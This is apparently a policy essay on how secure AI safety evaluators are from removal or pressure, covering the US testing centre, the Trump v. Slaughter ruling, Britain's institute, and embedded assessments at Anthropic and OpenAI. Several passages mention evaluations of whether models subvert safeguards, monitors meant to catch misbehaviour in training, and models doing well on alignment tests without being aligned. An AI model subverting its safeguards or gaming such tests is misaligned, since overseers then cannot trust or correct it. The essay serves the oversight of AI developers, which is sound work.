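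The successor, Chris Fall, had led the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned in July after about three months, and Collins (2026), in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*, reports that nobody gave a reason. His resignation is weak evidence of pressure, because he might have objected to how officials treated the centre or left for ordinary reasons. Since then, the head of the centre's parent institute has also served as the centre's acting director.

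The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. In August, members of Congress began asking why, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. No public explanation has emerged. Outsiders can't tell whether the centre is softening its findings, keeping accurate ones secret or just producing fewer.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. They spoke anonymously to avoid repercussions for people who still work at the centre. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre.

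Critics worry that officials could alter or play down the centre's findings to please the AI industry. The administration has asked companies to police themselves, and evidence that a leading American model was dangerous might embarrass it. If the reports go only to the White House, their main reader can also replace the centre's leaders.

Others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more of the prominence and money it needs. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets, and in July the White House left it off the list of agencies in a new cybersecurity programme, InternetUA reports. Independent testing does little good if nobody consults the tester. A company that ignores the centre might also pay attention if it knew the president would see the results.

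Both views could be right. Access to the White House could help the centre get a dangerous model fixed, but it would not ensure that staff report the danger. The centre could have that access and still protect its findings if it briefed the White House and also published its results on a fixed schedule. OpenAI has also called for more money and support for the centre, which is encouraging, although a company might prefer a well-funded tester that keeps its results private.

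### What the Supreme Court decided about removal

Congress used to protect some officials by creating commissions whose members the president could dismiss only for causes such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court upheld such protection for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935. The Court overruled that decision by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026.

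The case concerned Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner whom President Trump had dismissed despite the legal limits. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so anyone who uses that power must answer to the president through the threat of removal. The majority held that executive power includes making binding rules, judging cases within the agency and suing private parties. The dissenting justices replied that the Constitution doesn't mention removal by the president and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887.

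On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the court upheld Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal, citing the Fed's distinct history. A new AI regulator would find it hard to claim a similar exception.

Slaughter had defended independence because it lets officials decide "on the merits, about the facts". James Burnham, a lawyer who served in both Trump administrations, disagreed in Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), arguing that every agency has to belong to one of the three branches of government. The democratic case for his position is that voters can replace a president who ignores a dangerous model, but not a protected commissioner who does the same. That argument is stronger on who should decide what to do with test results than on who should be free to report them.

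The ruling changes little at CAISSI for now, since the administration could already remove its director within days. It matters more for proposals to create an AI regulator that could block releases or fine companies, because the president could probably dismiss that regulator's leaders at will. A body that only ran tests and published the results might have a better claim to protection, because it wouldn't be enforcing anything against private companies. But this is uncertain, because the court did not define the limits of executive power. The court also left open whether the president can directly remove lower-ranking officers appointed by a department head, and the ruling may affect the job security of ordinary civil servants.

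The Congressional Research Service mentions other tools that Congress still has: requiring the Senate to confirm officials, setting a minimum number of members for a decision, and requiring a majority large enough that at least one member of the party opposing the president must agree. Some of these would work badly for an AI regulator that has to act quickly. For example, if the regulator needed three members to stop a release, a president could block it from doing so by dismissing all but two.

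Procedural rules look more promising, because the court has never questioned Congress's power to set general ones for agencies. A law could require the testing centre to publish its findings by a deadline and to record any changes other officials made to them. The president could still dismiss the director after a report he disliked, but the public would have the report. In the decision rule, publication might also raise L, since it would be easier to identify later an overseer who had left out a serious danger.

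### Britain's institute

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of a government department, and no statute guarantees its existence. Ministers could cut its budget or merge it into another body. In February 2025, the government renamed it, replacing "Safety" with "Security".

The institute's staff are still harder to remove individually. Most British civil servants stay in their posts when the government changes, and the law requires departments to recruit them on merit. Employment law also protects them from unfair dismissal after a qualifying period. A minister who disliked a test result would find it easier to reorganise the institute than to dismiss the person who wrote it up.

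The British institute's larger budget lets it hire specialists and run tests that its American counterpart might have to skip. But even a British official with a secure job may hesitate to publish a harsh report, because the developer can withhold its next model from the institute.

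## How secure are outside AI evaluators?

Private evaluators depend on developers for access just as government testers do, but they have no government to support them if a developer refuses. METR and Transluce take no fee from the companies they assess, so what they would lose if removed is mainly access. That access lets their staff study unreleased models, read training records and question the people who built the systems. They can publish findings that nobody else outside the company could produce, which probably helps them attract donations and good researchers.

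Few companies can offer such access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier embedded assessments at only two developers. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of the system that monitors the company's AI agents. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. Google and Meta joined Anthropic and OpenAI in answering a detailed METR questionnaire, which is useful but reveals much less than an embedded assessment.

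If an evaluator spread its work evenly over those four developers, each would account for 25%, well above the usual benchmark of 10% or 15% for auditors. If only two developers allowed embedded work, losing one would eliminate half of the evaluator's work.

These evaluators would still have work if they lost access. METR could test models that anyone can use or download, and Transluce plans to continue its fully public research. Evaluators with other business have less to lose. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the consulting firm Accenture as one of its evaluators, and a company of that size could lose Anthropic's work with little effect on its business. The loss might still matter to the team that does the work, as losing a big client matters to a local audit office.

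Some evaluators could also gain a great deal from a developer's goodwill. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, is one of OpenAI's new assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is a good sign for Goodfire's independence. But an evaluator that hoped for such an offer could lose far more than its next contract by displeasing the developer.

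### How the pressure differs from an auditor's

Most of the differences between auditors and AI evaluators make the evaluator's position weaker:

| | Company auditor | Outside AI evaluator | Effect on the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of clients | Often dozens or hundreds | A handful of developers | Raises R |
| Legal mandate | Listed companies must have an audit | Mostly voluntary so far | Raises d, since the developer may not need a replacement |
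| Liability | Large lawsuits can follow a missed failure | No comparable record of lawsuits | Lowers L |
| Agreed standards | A set test and required wording | No settled methods for the largest risks | Leaves more room for soft wording and honest disagreement |
| Later proof of error | A bankruptcy is public and usually easy to date | Harm may be rare, delayed or hard to trace | Lowers L |
| Who pays | The client | Often donors | Lowers R, and may reward alarming findings |

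Low liability also makes the threat of removal more powerful. With the earlier numbers (R = 4, d = 0.5, F = 1 and L = 10), the threat raises an auditor's threshold for speaking from 9% to 27%. If an evaluator faces the same threat but is unlikely to be sued, so that L is only 4, its threshold would rise from 20% to 60%, an increase of 40 percentage points compared with the auditor's 18.

The example leaves out conscience, which may influence evaluators as much as it does safety staff. Many of the evaluators' funders also think advanced AI is dangerous, so an evaluator that keeps quiet about a danger could lose some of its donors. Donors could even push the threshold for reporting a danger too low, because an evaluator that keeps saying everything is fine may find it harder to raise money.

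An auditor who disagrees with a client about a going-concern paragraph can point to the auditing standard, but evaluators who assess whether people could lose control of AI have no equivalent. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of this risk nascent and notes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to know whether training just taught the models to do well on those tests. Two competent evaluators could reach different conclusions from the same evidence, and a developer could choose the more lenient one without pressuring either to change their judgment.

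Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a partial remedy: having the evaluator confirm or refute the developer's specific safety claims. Apollo will assess four such claims at OpenAI, including that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert their safeguards during internal use. A single clear counterexample would refute that claim, so the evaluator has less room for vague wording than in a general essay on risk. The evaluator can still conclude that it was unable to assess the claim, which is more likely if the developer limits access.

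Deeper access may also raise L. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because it arose much earlier in development. An evaluator that saw only the finished model therefore has a good excuse for missing the problem, but one that spent months inside the AI company would have a weaker excuse, and its reputation would suffer more.

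### The agreements of October and November 2026

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting an outside review team with ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of its own risk staff. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

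Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16, with four assessors: Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Goodfire will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work. The other agreements are closer to independent assessments:

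| Evaluator and host | Length and team | What it examines | What it can't freely publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Non-public information, and any result about internal-only models |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four months, six people | Whether models try to subvert safeguards, and whether anyone would detect it | Confidential information, and some of what employees tell it |
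| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments planned, one agreed only preliminarily | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), and the monitors meant to catch it | Confidential information |
| METR at Anthropic | Ongoing, six people | Anthropic's risks and its own assessments of them | Non-public information |

Transluce has published the fullest terms. OpenAI pays for computing, equipment and workspace but does not pay Transluce. OpenAI must approve each member of the embedded team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These grounds are reasonable, since the team will read material that rivals would want. But OpenAI could stretch "conflict of interest" to cover someone who has publicly criticised it. Companies in China got milder audit opinions by influencing which partner the audit firm assigned, so a company's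 power to approve individuals can matter even when it doesn't choose the organisation.

If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it starts with its contact at the company and can then go to OpenAI's executives and the foundation's Safety and Security Committee. It can also raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee will receive the unredacted report. This is probably the best protection in the agreement, because managers can keep a finding from the public but not from the body that can stop a release. The committee resembles an audit committee in this respect, but OpenAI, not the committee, made the agreement with Transluce. Transluce's announcement contains no terms on ending the pilot early and gives the committee no say over renewal.

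The timing is awkward for Transluce because it may be writing its report while it negotiates for better access. The six-week pilot ends in January, and the two organisations intend to follow it with a more complete assessment in early 2027, whose details are still open. Belgian companies were most likely to replace their auditor when a going-concern opinion came just before renewal. But Transluce has publicly announced the planned follow-up. If it never happens, people will ask why, which makes it harder for OpenAI to drop Transluce quietly.

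Apollo's four months are safer only because they postpone the question of renewal. METR's position at Anthropic is "ongoing" but not guaranteed, and having no end date gives METR more future access to protect. A fixed period that the company could not cut short would be more secure than an open-ended one that depends on its goodwill.

Money seems to be a minor concern in most of these agreements, although Apollo usually charges a fee. Anthropic writes that its evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Taken literally, operational independence is hard for any embedded team to achieve, since it works on the company's laptops, in its offices and with its permission.

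### The right to report what is missing

An embedded evaluator can't publish everything it sees, and few people think it should, because some of the material would help attackers or competitors. But a developer could use the same confidentiality to weaken an unwelcome report by withholding the data behind it or deleting the evidence for it.

The agreements deal with this by letting evaluators describe the gaps. Transluce will publish what additional access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It can also disclose whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected them. Apollo Research has similar rights. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" and treats them as an essential part of the deal. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

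METR has already used such a right at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

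So Anthropic could not make the redactions look minor. Readers learned that most of the best evidence was missing and could discount the report accordingly, but they could not interpret that evidence for themselves. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to put it together. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment where independent checking would be most useful.

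Auditors also publish opinions without their working papers, and investors accept this. PCAOB inspectors can later examine those papers and punish poor work, whereas no regulator routinely inspects an AI evaluator's evidence. Delivering Transluce's full report to OpenAI's safety committee partly substitutes for such inspection, but the committee checks OpenAI, not Transluce, and has no particular reason to notice if an evaluator has been too lenient.

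Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule is fair to OpenAI because it stops rumours from appearing as findings. But a reader who learns only that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement can't tell whether the statement was false, secret or embarrassing.

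Employees may not tell evaluators much. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI approves certain employees in advance to talk to Apollo. If anyone else contacts Apollo, it has to bring OpenAI in before a substantive conversation. An employee who wants to warn Apollo would therefore have to do it with OpenAI's knowledge, weeks after the company dismissed METR's main technical contact. Charnock and colleagues point out that staff may censor themselves around evaluators anyway, or move sensitive discussions to places the evaluators can't see.

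None of these rights protects an evaluator from removal. An evaluator who reports that a company refused six requests has published an adverse judgment, and the company may resent it as much as a bad test result. The rights also cover only gaps in the report, not the end of the relationship. Unlike a listed company that changes auditors, an AI developer may not have to announce that it has stopped working with an evaluator.

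### Did the companies keep their September promises?

Critics of OpenAI's programme say it falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow access and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx considers interviews essential because employees can tell evaluators what the evaluators have missed. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon quietly.

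Two of the evaluators say their access is limited. Transluce wrote in its announcement that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo considers its access too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale think Apollo might not be able to reach a definitive finding.

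Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, replied that the company is giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. The company also told NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and there is a process for getting statements from OpenAI about what they learn informally.

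Some of the limits have a good explanation. Charnock and colleagues, who strongly favour embedded assessments, acknowledge that internal messages mix safety discussions with personal information and company strategy. Evaluators who test live systems can trigger false alarms or disrupt ordinary work, and courts may later require a company to produce the documents it shared. A company that had just dismissed staff over alleged leaks would also find it hard to open its message archive to twenty outsiders. But these are reasons to promise less than Altman did. Mowshowitz seems right that the programme is welcome, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but that it doesn't meet the commitment of September 12.

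In *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, 春夏冬 (2026) reports that six METR employees can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as fully as the company's own risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. METR's November report shows how much Anthropic can remove this way. METR saw far more at Anthropic than Transluce will at OpenAI, but readers of the two evaluators' reports may end up with about the same amount of evidence.

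Better access can also make an evaluator more vulnerable by giving it more to lose. In the example above, the evaluator had R = 4, L = 4 and a threshold of 60%. If employee-like access doubled R and changed nothing else, the threshold would reach 100%, and the evaluator would have no reason to warn anyone. If deeper access also doubled L, because the evaluator would have no excuse for missing a problem, the threshold would be 56%. The effect of wider access on how outspoken evaluators are therefore depends on how much blame they expect for missing a problem. People who ask for employee-like access should also ask for security of tenure.

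Apollo and Transluce have publicly criticised their access terms while they still need OpenAI's goodwill, which is encouraging. Complaining about access is probably safer than reporting that a valuable model is dangerous, since it causes the company some embarrassment but doesn't delay a release. Still, an evaluator that was badly frightened of OpenAI would not have complained in public at all.

### METR was invited back

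METR's record is the best evidence against a strong chilling effect. Its first embedded assessment at Anthropic found several monitoring weaknesses that the company hadn't known about. Seven months later, Anthropic gave METR a larger team and better access. At OpenAI, METR and Redwood expected to spend two days on the Hugging Face investigation. When early drafts of their report revealed gaps, OpenAI agreed to two more visits. OpenAI has now chosen METR for further work, even though the investigation concerned one of the most embarrassing events in the company's history.

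METR did not become noticeably gentler after it got better access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out alongside its main report in November. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models in question posed a low risk of catastrophe, but it thought Anthropic might already have crossed one of its own early warning thresholds.

OpenAI announced its agreement with METR eleven days after METR's critical reports on Anthropic appeared. Strict audit offices tend to win fewer new clients, but the reports did not stop OpenAI from choosing METR. However, the two had surely been negotiating for some time.

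Suppose a tolerant company invites a critical evaluator back 95% of the time and an intolerant one does so half the time. Someone who initially thought the two types equally likely should be 66% confident that a company is tolerant after it renews one invitation, and 78% confident after it renews a second. That is useful evidence, but the company might still drop an evaluator over a worse finding.

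METR may also be unusual. It is probably the best-known outside evaluator, and both companies had publicly promised to host evaluators, so excluding it would have looked terrible. They could drop a smaller evaluator without attracting much comment. The weaknesses METR found in March were also useful to Anthropic because it could fix them. Similarly, auditors are thanked more often for finding a faulty invoice system than for doubting a company's survival. METR has not yet had to tell either company, while working inside it, to cancel a profitable release.

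METR's record also doesn't show how evaluators who have never been invited behave. A developer that avoids strict evaluators from the start never has to dismiss them. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers who commission reviews case by case may be more willing to do so when they expect a favourable result.

### What Illinois and the European Union require

SB 315, a 2026 Illinois law, requires large frontier developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent ..." of their compliance, beginning in 2028. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, much as American companies do for audits of their accounts, but the auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer or receive pay that depends on the result.

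The mandate requires a developer to have an auditor, but it protects a strict one only if the available replacements would reach similar conclusions. With few qualified firms and no agreed methods, a developer has a good chance of finding an auditor that agrees with it.

Under the ban on result-based pay, an auditor can still hope to win next year's contract, and the duty to hire an auditor every year doesn't by itself require a developer to keep the same one. An Illinois auditor's security will therefore depend on how easily the developer can replace it and how much the public learns when that happens.

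The audit is also narrower than METR's or Apollo's evaluations. It checks whether developers complied with the section of the law that requires them to publish a safety framework, including how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. Auditors should have less room to soften their findings because it is easier to check whether a company did what it promised than whether its model is safe, but a company with a weak framework could pass every year.

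Signatories to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", as quoted by Charnock and colleagues. They can skip external evaluation if the model is at least as safe as another that has already been assessed, or if they searched early and found no suitable evaluator. The second exception allows for the shortage of evaluators, but it also gives developers less reason to search hard.

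The Code comes unusually close to forbidding removal. Signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who test their released models in good faith and publish what they find. Technical retaliation presumably includes closing an evaluator's account, an ordinary way to end its access. But the promise doesn't cover unreleased models, where an embedded evaluator's access is most valuable.

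### Which proposals would make evaluators safer?

The AI Evaluator Forum publishes a standard, AEF-1, on the minimum conditions under which outside assessments should operate. Transluce will use it to document its conditions at OpenAI. If every evaluator did the same, readers could see when one developer had refused something another had granted. They could also see whether a developer's terms got worse after a critical report, which would help to expose retaliation that stops short of removal. Like the rules on disclosing auditor changes, the standard makes bad treatment more visible and relies on embarrassment to discourage it.

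The forum's open letter goes further in one respect, because funding that continues after an unflattering conclusion would reduce R for any evaluator that charges a fee. It would help METR and Transluce less, because they need access that continues after such a conclusion, and a donor can't provide that.

Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms, which would stop a developer from choosing the evaluator who accepts the weakest conditions. The developer could still choose the most lenient evaluator, unless someone else made the choice.

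Charnock and colleagues offer the most detailed plan, in which evaluators would have a continuous presence and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. A developer would have to provide the information an evaluator requests or explain why not. It could redact only sensitive information, under narrow rules, and the evaluator would state whether the redactions mattered. Serious concerns would go to the board or a body such as OpenAI's safety committee, and eventually to the government if nobody else dealt with them. The developer would also have to publish its response to the recommendations.

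Quarterly reports would have benefits the plan doesn't emphasise. No single bad report would decide an evaluator's future, and a missing report would let outsiders notice a removal within three months, even if the company announced nothing. Evaluators would also find it harder to soften a finding, because they would have to explain in the next report where the concern had come from.

However, OpenAI's own principles give the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Security researchers follow the same practice, since publishing an unfixed flaw could help attackers. But many safety problems can't be fixed in a few weeks, and if OpenAI released a model during the delay, people would start using it before they were warned.

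Charnock and colleagues recognise that evaluators who spend years inside a company may grow too close to it. They suggest that the evaluators' colleagues who work elsewhere review the findings, which is sensible and cheaper than changing the whole organisation. Italian towns got stricter auditors partly because the new auditors lived further away. However, the executive summary of the plan doesn't include a minimum term for the evaluator or any limit on a developer's power to end the arrangement.

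That omission is surprising given the inspectors the plan takes as its model. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, bank supervisors keep a permanent presence at the largest American banks, and nobody may slaughter an animal for human food unless a federal inspector is present. The government employs these inspectors, so the companies can't dismiss them. A slaughterhouse that locked its inspector out would also have to stop work, whereas an AI developer could keep training its model after removing its evaluators. A contract could partly copy the slaughterhouse rule by requiring the developer to pause specified work until the evaluators return or an independent body appoints replacements.
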